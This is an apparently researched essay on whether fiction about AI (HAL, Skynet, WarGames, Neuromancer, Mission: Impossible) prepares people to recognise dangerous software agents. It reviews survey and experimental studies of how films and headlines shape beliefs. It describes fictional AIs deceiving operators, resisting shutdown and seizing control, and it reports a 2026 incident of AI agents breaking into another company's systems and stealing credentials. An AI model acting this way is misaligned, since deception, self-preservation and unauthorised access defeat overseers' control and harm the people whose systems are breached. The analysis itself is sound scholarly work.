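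Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, factual as well as fictional, and sorted them by theme. They found four hopes, each paired with a fear:

- People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life free of work and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires and fear that people will stop needing one another.
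- They hope for power over others and fear that the machines will turn against them.

Of the four fears, only the fear of an uprising requires a hostile machine. In the other three, AI does what people wanted and they regret it. Stories about AI therefore cover a wider range of fears than *Terminator* suggests, though a list of themes does not show how large an audience each one has reached.

Counts published since 2022 do not show how often fictional AI has a body. Peiro and colleagues did not score whether AI characters had bodies, and neither did the newsletter. *Robots in movies* (2024) analyses 34 popular films and franchises, but it covers only social robots, which have bodies by definition. *The Representation of Artificial Intelligence Characters in Cinema* (2026) closely compares four films, too few to show what is typical. Osawa and colleagues' paper and Noessel's blog remain the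 best sources for scores of embodiment across all kinds of AI, but neither covers the 2020s.

### Famous AIs without a human body

Several of the best-known AIs in fiction run on a network, a spaceship or a mainframe, so many people already know stories about bodiless machines. Those stories may not be enough to prepare them for software agents, because a machine can lack a body and still make itself obvious. The table below lists how openly each AI acts and how people find out.

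| Work | What the AI is | What it wants | How openly it acts | How people find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | A machine that runs an underground civilisation | Nothing of its own; it serves its users | Openly, since everyone depends on it | Small faults accumulate until it stops |
| Murray Leinster, "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) | One faulty home computer on a network | To be as useful as possible | Openly; it advertises on every screen | A repairman hears about its answers and tracks it down |
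| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer | To complete the mission and stay switched on | By deception, then murder | A part it reported as failing turns out to work |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A computer in charge of American nuclear missiles | To prevent war by ruling the world | Openly, by ultimatum | It tells them |
| *WarGames* (1983) | A military computer that simulates wars | To win a game | Its moves look like a Soviet attack | The teenager who started the game realises that it is still playing |
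| William Gibson, *Neuromancer* (1984) | Wintermute, an AI that a wealthy family owns | To merge with another AI and escape its limits | Secretly, through people it recruits | The thieves it hired work out who is paying them |
| *The Terminator* and sequels (from 1984) | Skynet, a military network | To survive | Openly, with missiles and robots | Its operators see it become self-aware and panic |
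| *Mission: Impossible* (2023 and 2025) | The Entity, a program with no fixed location | Survival and control, and finally the end of humanity | Secretly at first, with forged voices and images | Intelligence agencies find it in their networks |

The computer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* has no face or legs, but it is conspicuous. The American president announces it to the world, and it soon demands a link to its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the link, it launches missiles until they restore it. The humans, not the computer, act in secret as they try to disarm the warheads. An official who had learned about AI from this film would expect a software threat to reveal itself openly.

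Skynet is similar. According to an Associated Press report on the WTOP website (July 2026), it attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States. It kills three billion people as soon as it becomes self-aware, so nobody has time to notice and stop it. The cyborgs it sends back in time provide nearly all the action on screen, because there is little to film in a computer network.

In *Terminator 3*, Skynet starts quietly. A computer virus spreads through civilian networks, and the military officer in charge is ordered by his superiors to activate Skynet to remove it. The officials mistake the virus for an ordinary attack, but it is Skynet itself, so they give control to the attacker. The franchise that people most often blame for misrecognition therefore contains a clear case of it, though this is probably not the scene that most viewers remember.

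In *WarGames*, the teenager David Lightman thinks he has broken into a games company and chooses to play "Global Thermonuclear War". When the military's computer fills its screens with Soviet missiles, the officers first believe the attack is real. Then they arrest Lightman and suspect him of working for the Soviets, while the computer carries on playing. It is pursuing the goal it was built to pursue, without malice, and can't tell the game from a war. The film is a very good account of a software agent that does harm while trying to win, and it reached a large audience that included Ronald Reagan.

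Leinster's story is less famous and in some ways more exact. Joe, a home computer with a manufacturing fault, starts answering any question anyone types, including how to commit an undetectable murder. The narrator, a repairman, explains that Joe only wants to work properly, unlike the ambitious robots that decide to wipe out the human race. When he asks for the central system to be shut down, the technician refuses because every business and government office depends on it. So by 1946 a writer had already offered a helpful but dangerous program as an alternative to the robot uprising, and had given a practical reason why switching it off might be difficult.

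In Forster's story, the Machine's repair equipment drags a man called Kuno back underground from the surface and kills a woman who comes to help him. But the disaster comes from decay. The music develops a flaw, the bathwater begins to smell, and people complain to a committee. Then they get used to each defect, and by the time the whole system fails they have forgotten how to live without it. Kuno warns his mother that the Machine is stopping, but she finds the idea absurd. The story resembles Christiano's slow loss of control more closely than any of the films do. The Royal Society puts it in a "notable sub-genre" of stories about AIs without bodies, together with Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. But the machines in Heinlein's and Banks's books are allies of the human characters or benevolent rulers, so those books offer little practice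 in recognising a threat.

HAL, Wintermute and the Entity hide what they are doing. HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist, and when the astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, it blames human error. Wintermute works through a former soldier whose personality it has rebuilt, and the thieves he recruits take some time to learn that their employer is a program. Gibson's world has a police force whose job is to stop AIs from growing too powerful. The Entity imitates the voice of an agent's colleague over the radio to send the agent the wrong way.

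These three come close to the behaviour that, according to the archetype claim, people cannot imagine. But each is also a character with a plan, which people must discover in time for the plot to work. Audiences may not enjoy even that much abstraction. Stat Significant's writer found the Entity dull, complained that the heroes of the 2025 film spend scene after scene explaining its master plan, and missed the charisma of a human villain. One reviewer's opinion is weak evidence, but it fits the Royal Society's point that drama favours human actors, and a studio that shared it would go back to robots.

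Bodiless AIs are therefore common enough in fiction to refute any strong version of the claim that fictional AIs have bodies. Anyone who has seen *WarGames* and *2001* has at least some familiarity with dangerous computers. It is still true that the AIs that reach the largest audiences usually have bodies, and that those without bodies tend to announce themselves or scheme like human villains.

### Pictures in the news

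Newspapers and film directors both have trouble depicting AI because a program has no physical form to photograph. Editors under time pressure use stock pictures, and according to a Royal Society report, those of human-like robots usually show a white plastic man with European features. The Society connects this with a long history of racist ideas that link whiteness to intelligence.

Many British print and online outlets illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator. The Society attributes this to a shortage of advertising income, which leads publications to look for familiar, sensational images. If this is right, the picture will be hard to replace, because each use makes it more familiar. Several projects are now trying to supply alternatives.

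The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has spent about a decade trying to interest the public in the dangers of AI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, told Scientific American in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the work began, every article about it "had a Terminator in it". In her experience, people asked to imagine a powerful AI think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems have no malevolence.

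The Society's statement is the judgement of people at its workshops, and Javorsky's is the recollection of someone with a reason to be annoyed; neither comes from a count. "Every article" is surely an exaggeration. But people who study the media and someone the media wrote about have independently described the same habit. A researcher could measure it by sampling articles on AI risk by year and recording whether each picture shows a robot, a film still, a person, a data centre or an abstract pattern. The same sample would show whether the pictures match the articles, since a sober report on software can appear under a picture of a red-eyed skull.

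Computing researchers seem to draw on more positive examples from fiction. Mubin, Wadibhasme and Jordan (2019), in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in research papers and found that most were neutral or utopian. If an expert is thinking of a helpful robot and an editor is thinking of a Terminator, the picture may have little to do with the article.

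Recent coverage of software agents uses different references, but they still come from fiction. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July. Skynet, a network, is a better analogy than a metal skeleton for a program that escapes onto the internet. But the Associated Press report also compared the breach to the alien queen learning to use a lift in *Aliens* and the velociraptors opening a door in *Jurassic Park*. Both scenes show a large predator that turns out to be cleverer than expected, although the intruder at Hugging Face was software.

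### What the stories leave out

Fiction's biggest omission is AIs acting in large numbers. When Osawa and colleagues scored fictional AIs for acting as a crowd, the human-like AIs, the largest group, averaged 0.01, while unintelligent machines had the highest average, 0.28. Clever AIs in fiction are nearly always individuals with a name. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones. Agent Smith, who multiplies in the *Matrix* sequels, is an exception, but his copies are identical men in suits who fight with their fists. No famous work of fiction shows hundreds of copies of one program dividing up a task and leaving notes for each other.

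These eight works also leave out routine detection. Nobody in them finds an AI by reading a login record, which is how a security team would most likely find one. Characters instead learn about the AI because it addresses them, because a hero has a hunch, or because missiles are already in flight. The astronauts who test HAL's supposedly faulty part come closest to routine checking, and they do it because HAL told them to replace the part. A scene of someone reading login records would be dull to watch and would take away the hero's role.

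Fiction also rarely depicts moderate harm. Nuclear weapons drive the plot in four of the eight works in the table. A program that steals passwords to improve its test score, disrupts a company for a month and stops when the test ends would hardly provide enough plot for a television episode. Viewers may conclude that an incident in which nobody died is not the kind of threat the films depicted.

The endings of these stories may be the worst guide to stopping a real AI. In "A Logic Named Joe", the repairman unplugs Joe and puts him in the cellar. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut removes HAL's memory modules by hand. Lightman gets the computer in *WarGames* to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. Even the Entity in the *Mission: Impossible* films, which has spread across the world's networks, ends up in a single handheld storage device.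 These methods would not help staff who have to revoke several hundred stolen credentials while copies of the program are still running on other people's machines.

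## Experiments on whether fiction changes beliefs about machines

In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Supporters of these weapons accused the campaign of scaring the public with ideas from films. Political scientists used surveys to test whether films shape what people expect from dangerous machines, and found less effect than either side of the debate had assumed.

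Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, first tested whether the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots affected public opinion. She surveyed 1,000 Americans about leaving targeting decisions to machines and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half read a question about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". She also asked one half about a ban on "autonomous weapons" and the other about a ban on "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons and supported a ban whichever words they read, and the small differences between the groups were within the margin of error. Her conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the name mainly to interest the media.

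Opposition to killer robots was strongest among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. These groups have better sources than films, though their members may also have seen films such as *Terminator*.

Opinion on autonomous weapons changes when a question gives people a reason to change their minds. A more frightening name for the same weapon gives them no new reason to oppose it. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). He accepted that most Americans oppose the weapons in principle, but found that support rises when the question presents them as more necessary.

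### The effect of films on opinion about autonomous weapons

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether the films themselves had an effect. They published the experiment in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and described it for general readers on the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of successful films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half answered it afterwards.

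The order of the questions was a form of priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before a question to see whether the answer changes. If years of robot films have left people with a fear that a reminder can bring out, those who had just gone through the list should have opposed the weapons more. Young and Carpenter found no significant effect of the reminder across the whole sample. The label "killer robots" again made no difference, even after they checked statistically whether another factor was hiding an effect.

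People who reported watching a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger among those who had answered the film questions first. Only the most devoted viewers showed this pattern.

When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views on autonomous weapons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical objections. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike these weapons more because of the weapons themselves than because of films or campaign slogans. The written answers support this only moderately, because people often don't know where their opinions came from. Someone who first encountered the idea of a merciless machine in a film may now express it as a worry about accountability.

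### What a sample of 1,000 can detect

A result of "no significant effect" can mean that films have no effect, or that the survey was too small to detect one. The standard error of a difference between two groups measures how much that difference would vary by chance from one survey to the next. For two groups of 500, if about half the population opposes the weapons, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 3.2 percentage points.

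Researchers usually call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a survey to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 9 percentage points with 500 people in each group. The table gives the same calculation for smaller effects.

| True difference in opposition | Chance that two groups of 500 reveal it | People needed in each group for an 80% chance |
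|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 16% | about 4,400 |
| 5 points | 35% | about 1,600 |
| 7 points | 60% | about 800 |
| 9 points | 81% | about 480 |

If reminding people of robot films turned three in every hundred of them against autonomous weapons, a survey of this size would miss the effect about five times in six. This calculation treats each answer as a yes or no. A graded scale would be slightly more sensitive, but it would probably still miss a small effect.

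The experiment is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Critics of the campaign implied that scary language caused much of the public's opposition. If so, the two groups should have differed by tens of points, and with 500 people in each, the experiment would almost certainly have detected that.

Both groups had also lived with these films for decades, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Young and Carpenter compared people who had just thought about films with people who had not, but almost everyone in both groups would already have known the idea of a killer robot. If *Terminator* changed what everyone expected in 1984, the two groups would still give the same answers today. Sharpe and colleagues could compare the invaded river with an uninvaded stream, but there is no equivalent population of American adults who have never come across a robot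 uprising in fiction.

### Why the link with heavy viewing is not causal

Young and Carpenter could randomly choose who saw the film questions first, but not who had spent years watching science fiction. People who watch a lot of it differ from other people in many ways that could affect their views on weapons. They may be younger or more interested in technology, and some may have enjoyed the films because they already distrusted machines. Statistical adjustment can account for differences the researchers measured, such as age, but not for those they didn't ask about.

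Interest in technology could plausibly lead people both to watch science fiction and to form views about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of a nationally representative panel of Americans. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as a source of progress, and also more likely to describe it as a danger that could get out of control. They probably watch more science fiction too, and could hold firm views about autonomous weapons even if the films contributed nothing.

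The stronger link among primed viewers is better evidence, because the order of the questions was random. It suggests that a reminder of the films changes the answers of people who know them well. But the reminder might work by bringing a film's plot to mind, or by prompting people to answer as science fiction fans, who may share a general suspicion of military technology. Also, half the sample reported their viewing only after answering the questions about weapons, and some may have remembered more of the films because they had just condemned killer robots.

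Small subgroups also produce unreliable results. If a fifth of the sample were heavy viewers, there would be about 100 of them in each half, and an effect would have to be around 20 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A significant result in a group that small means either that the effect is very large or that chance has exaggerated it. Until somebody repeats the experiment with many more science fiction fans, the result is little more than a reasonable lead.

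Even if films make fans more hostile to autonomous weapons, that would not show that the fans are wrong. Someone who opposes the weapons after watching *WarGames*, in which a military computer cannot tell a game from a war, has learned a sensible lesson. The claim about institutions requires that fiction give people a mistaken idea of what a dangerous AI is like, and researchers cannot test that by asking people whether to ban a weapon.

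### What happens when people watch a story

Some researchers have shown people a story and compared them with others who had not seen it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students at a German university a complete film. They randomly assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science fiction film without robots that was of similar length and released the same summer. The two groups found their films equally absorbing.

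Afterwards the students rated statements about robots that care for elderly people, such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". Those who had watched the robot film reported a clearer idea of such robots, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. Two weeks later, when the students answered the same questions online, the gap was almost unchanged at 0.97.

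Students who saw the film had a clearer idea of the robots but were not significantly more willing to use one, either immediately afterward or two weeks later. The groups differed by 0.16 and then 0.12 on a five-point scale. Appel and colleagues argue that the film had an indirect effect, because students with a clearer idea of the robots felt more connected to them, and those who felt more connected were more willing to use them. But only the choice of film was random, so students who already liked robots could have given high ratings for both connection and willingness whatever they had watched.

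With 28 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large, so it may have missed a smaller effect of the film on willingness. The students were mostly women, with an average age of 21. The film is also friendly, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

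This is the best experimental support for the idea that films teach people what a machine is like. After one viewing, students had a definite picture of a kind of robot that few of them could have encountered, and it lasted at least two weeks. But the scale measured how clear the picture felt, not how accurate it was. A person could leave *Terminator* with an equally clear idea of AI and be wrong about nearly all of it. A second experiment could show *Terminator* to one group and a film about a bodiless program to another, ask both how a dangerous AI would behave, and score their answers against real incidents.

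Appel and colleagues also describe earlier work suggesting that viewers discount some of what they see. Readers often use information from a story, even when it is false, to answer questions about the real world. Rapp and colleagues found that readers still do this when the setting is fantastic, but less often than when it is ordinary. Most stories about dangerous AI take place in a future or an imaginary world, so they may teach less than realistic thrillers such as Tom Clancy's novels, which are set in a world almost identical to the reader's.

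### A story's lesson and its effect on political views

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran a larger set of experiments on dystopian fiction in which young heroes rebel against a cruel government. The stories are about human tyrants, but the experiments help in judging how strong the effect of fiction can be. One experiment had 272 adults recruited online, and the other two had a total of more than 700 college-age people.

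In the first experiment, some people read a passage from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent* and watched scenes from the film, while others did neither. They then rated how justifiable various actions are against an unjust government, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"). People who had not seen a story rated armed rebellion 13 on average, compared with 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*.

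To test whether the rise came from the violence in the films rather than their plots, Jones and Paris showed some people in the second experiment violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no political theme. These viewers did not become significantly more accepting of political violence, while those who saw *The Hunger Games* did.

In the third experiment, the comparison group read and watched real news about the 2013 and 2014 protests in Thailand, including footage of tear gas and bloody injuries. They rated armed rebellion at 23, almost the same as the 24 from people who saw nothing. People exposed to *The Hunger Games* rated it at 29. In *Good Authority*, Jones and Paris concluded that fictional stories are sometimes more powerful than real news.

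That conclusion is a little stronger than this experiment supports. The five-point gap between *The Hunger Games* and no media was not significant, and the six-point gap between the film and the news was significant only on a lenient test. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which check for a change in only one direction and make significance easier to reach. The evidence is much stronger when they combine the *Hunger Games* groups and the no-media groups from all three experiments. Among these 550 people, the story raised the rating of armed rebellion from 20 to 27, a difference of about three and a half standard errors.

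The story changed some political views but not ratings of peaceful civil disobedience or trust in politicians, although many people expect dark fiction to reduce that trust. The change matched the lesson of the plot, that violence may be necessary against a tyrant. If robot films work the same way, they should affect judgements their plots are about, such as whether to let a computer control weapons. There would be little reason to expect them to affect whether an employee finds a 3 a.m. login suspicious.

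Jones and Paris's data also illustrate the trouble with relying on viewing habits. Participants who already knew *The Hunger Games* rated violent action 8 points higher than those who did not, a gap about as large as the experiment's effect. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the gap to 6 points, and other differences that Jones and Paris did not measure could account for some or all of the rest.

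### Headlines about extinction and concern about present harm

Some critics argue that news stories about AI causing human extinction distract the public from the harm AI already does. This resembles the claim that images of killer robots leave people unprepared for less dramatic threats. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument about news stories with 10,800 people in three experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and the United Kingdom.

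The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories differed in content but not in tone. Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harm. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of causing present harm, by 0.18. In the second, they thought such harm would matter less if it happened, by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of significant after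 correcting for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

These results are strong evidence that one kind of worry doesn't simply replace another in people's minds. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because people rating risks on a scale can give every risk a high score, but a ministry with one team of inspectors has to choose which risks to work on. An official could read a report on extinction, stay just as worried about ordinary software, and still lose the afternoon she would have spent on that software. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than watching films for years.

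In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that prompt people to act. Those messages may not give people the most accurate idea of the danger.

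### Human-like words and menacing pictures

Many writers think that fiction makes people see AI systems as human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) states that decades of science fiction have reinforced this habit, but cites no experiment that shows it. The effect of human-like language about AI, such as saying that a model "thinks", is easier to test than the effect of a lifetime of films. If such language shifted people's expectations in a few minutes, it would be reasonable to suspect that films do so over years.

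Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of the same articles for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Where one version had the phrase "think and make the decisions they do" in a statement that nobody understands how models work, the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Some articles were about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages, and the researchers kept 815 responses from people who passed a comprehension test.

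Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or negligible. When they combined the data for both kinds of software, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions on every question but one, where it was inconclusive. Human-like wording therefore had little or no effect on people's views about who is to blame for harm, whether humans could lose control, or whether AI will replace workers.

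Of the 815 people, 97 read neither version and were given unedited excerpts about catastrophic risk, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their opinion had really changed than if it had not. They also used more human-like language to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Nobody had reworded the excerpts to make AI sound human, so a frightening account of a machine may be enough to make readers treat it as a character.

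Readers of the catastrophe articles also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is less reliable because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The readers' answers about losing control of AI, the subject closest to the plots of robot films, were inconclusive.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to comparing robots with software. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI with one of four sets of pictures:

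- an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri;
- two friendly-looking household robots;
- a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film;
- no picture.

Some people also read a sentence on how AI could improve lives, a sentence on how it could end humanity, or both. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, banning it and funding research on it.

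The pictures alone made no significant difference. People who had seen a Terminator supported AI about as much as people who had seen a smart speaker. The sentences had a small effect. People who read the hopeful one supported AI more than those who read the frightening one, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. That is roughly the smallest effect that two groups of 500 can reliably detect, so Young and Carpenter would have had trouble detecting an effect of that size in their experiment.

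Pictures and text had a joint effect. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the smart speaker and read the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains and read about the end of humanity. Chance probably widened this gap, because these were the two extremes of sixteen groups of about 120 people. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI needed a sentence with the same message to understand what a picture implied. A newspaper that puts a Terminator above a sober article on software may do less damage than critics suppose, though the same picture could make an alarming article more alarming.

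None of this shows whether people judge a dangerous robot differently from a dangerous program. The film villains included both robots and a computer network, and the only software pictured alone was a harmless assistant. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) describes a survey with a more suitable structure. It varied whether the AI was a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a remotely controlled robot in scenarios such as giving directions to a confused hospital visitor. But the survey measured how acceptable people found helpful machines, not how dangerous they would find harmful ones.

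A researcher could adapt that design by keeping the harm the same and changing only whether the machine has a body. In one version a robot nurse would give patients the wrong drug, and in the other a scheduling program would send the wrong drug to the ward. If readers of the robot version called for an investigation more often, that would suggest people take a threat more seriously when it has a body. Fiction might not be the cause, since people may find physical objects easier to imagine than programs.

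### Stories sent to legislators

Nearly all of these experiments used students or members of the public, although the claim about institutions concerns officials. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023), is an exception. It reports a field experiment in which an AI policy organisation, working with the researchers, emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI. Some emails contained a story and others expert information, and the researchers recorded whether the legislators engaged with the material. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than a basic message about the organisation.

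Legislators therefore give their attention to more than technical evidence, even on a technical subject. This gives some support to Daniel and Musgrave's argument that busy officials also learn from stories. But the emails did not contain stories about robot uprisings, so they cannot show whether legislators would have followed up or deleted a warning that sounded like a film. Unlike a real intrusion, an email from a policy organisation also has a subject line identifying its topic.

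### Opinions and noticing

The archetype hypothesis predicts what people notice, but these experiments measured what people think or, in the legislators' case, what they read. In every experiment about machines, the questions or messages made clear that the subject was AI, robots or autonomous weapons, whereas the fish in Sharpe and colleagues' study had to detect the scent of a bass for themselves. A person who says that AI is a serious danger may still fail to recognise it in a list of failed logins, and someone who thinks the subject absurd may spot it at once because she reads such lists for a living.

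No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned staff to watch a film and then put them through an unexplained incident. The experiment would need some incidents caused by an AI agent and others caused by a human hacker or a software fault. Suppose that people who had watched a film about a rogue program blamed an AI in 50 of 100 incidents caused by an AI, compared with 30 for everyone else. Suppose they also blamed an AI in 30 of 100 incidents caused by a human, compared with 10 for everyone else. The film would mainly have made them more suspicious, even though they identified more of the AI incidents. Sih and colleagues described the same problem in prey, which can avoid more predators by fleeing more readily, but then also flee from more harmless things.

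Such an experiment would also be hard to run at a useful size. With 50 security staff in each group and one incident each, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference were at least about 28 percentage points. Giving each person several incidents would make the experiment more sensitive, but by the second or third the staff would probably have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

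## Surveys and interviews on how people picture AI danger

Experiments measure how much people's answers change after they read a headline or watch a film, but they reveal little about how people already picture AI. To learn that, researchers have to ask people to describe AI in their own words. Respondents often describe robots, but fewer hostile ones than the claim about institutions would suggest.

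### Sixty interviews in Budapest

The most detailed evidence comes from Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

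Each interview lasted between half an hour and an hour. The students first said whatever came to mind about AI and robots. Then they imagined a very good and a very bad long-term future, however unlikely, and in a separate part of the interview, they said what they actually expected. The interviewers also asked directly about science fiction, so Vicsek and Pinter counted the references that students made without prompting. Fifty of the 60 made at least one. Many thought first of *Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*, a television series of mostly dark stories about technology. About a third of the students used a title instead of a description, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked to imagine a distant negative future.

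Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up unprompted. Of the other 52, 43 did so, almost the same proportion. Students' opinions about whether films had influenced them were therefore a poor guide to whether they talked about AI in terms of films, and surveys that ask people where their ideas come from probably have the same weakness. The seven may still have been right about themselves. David Sylvan's objection about Tom Clancy applies here too, since people can cite a story to illustrate a view they would hold anyway. Hughes and Kitzinger, whom Vicsek and Pinter cite, found that people in British focus groups used fiction more to illustrate their points than as a source of facts.

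Some students had picked up ideas from films they hadn't seen. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who never watched science fiction, knew about machine takeovers from other people and from internet jokes. Most of those who cited films as an influence could name only one or two.

The ideas that spread this way are probably simpler than the films themselves. One student thought that four out of five robot films were about robots taking control of people. In Stat Significant's analysis of film summaries, AI characters were villains only about half the time, and not every villain wants to rule the world. If other people's memories are like this student's, the variety in fiction does little to broaden their expectations, and a film such as *WarGames* may affect those expectations less than its audience figures suggest.

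### Imagining a future and expecting it

Vicsek and Pinter distinguish between imagining a future and expecting it. People can imagine a future if they can describe it, even if they are sure it will never happen, and they expect it if they think it is likely. A student may be able to describe a war against robots in detail without expecting one, and may expect hospitals to improve without being able to say how.

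More than half of the students said that the negative future was easier to talk about. Some said the positive one was easier, but Vicsek and Pinter suspect wishful thinking in some of these cases. When describing bad futures, the students talked about burning cities, machine dictatorships, survivors in small communities, and people with nothing useful left to do, as in the film *WALL-E*. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and that every country would be safer. Many hoped that machines would make life easier by cooking, cleaning and washing the dishes. They made only a few references to hopeful fiction (*Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*).

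They call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and explain it by a shortage of hopeful stories to draw on. That is plausible, but the interviews include no comparison that could confirm it. People may find disasters easier to describe than paradises, whether or not they have seen films about them. Asking the same students about good and bad futures for cities or medicine would show whether the gap is specific to AI.

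The wording of the questions may also have encouraged students to talk about robots. In an exchange that Vicsek and Pinter quote, the interviewer asks for a very negative future to which "robots and artificial intelligence" contribute, so a student who answered with robots was partly repeating the question. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that people think of AI as having a body, but better evidence that people borrow their plots from films, which that question did not mention.

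Two students regarded science fiction as highly realistic and six as entirely unrealistic. Most saw some truth in it but thought writers had exaggerated to hold an audience. A few disliked the negativity so much that they became more positive about AI. The students typically placed highly negative futures 100 to 200 years away. This is temporal distancing, in which people accept that a fictional danger is possible but place it in the far future. Vicsek and Pinter link it to psychological research suggesting that people feel less motivated to act on threats that seem remote. The interviewers had asked for visions 50 to 100 years ahead, which may have encouraged distant dates, although the students went well beyond that range.

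A student who expects no robot war before 2125 may well be right, but the distancing does harm if the student also expects no AI to act against people's wishes until the next century. Vicsek and Pinter worry that the most vivid dangers are remote, while nearer problems such as biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation have no comparable stories. Neither group of dangers includes a software agent that breaks into other people's computers to reach a goal. This fits the archetype claim, since the students had a detailed template for one kind of dangerous AI and apparently none for this one. But the interviewers had asked for very negative futures, so students picturing the end of civilisation had little reason to mention a break-in at a company.

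Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots, a worry that Kelsey Piper and others have also expressed. They offer this as an implication of the interviews, and did not test how students reacted to a real warning. The closest first-hand account comes from a focus group on AI in medicine, described in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*. One participant had probably first learned about AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, and so associated it with "a fantasy world". However, that person was talking about AI in general, not responding to a warning.

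### After people had used AI

In the first wave of interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they did not regard as real AI, so films were often their main source of ideas. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied more on that experience and talked more about misinformation, job losses and whether automated decisions were fair. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that AI would not make real art for a very long time, if ever. Three years later, some worried that it was already doing so.

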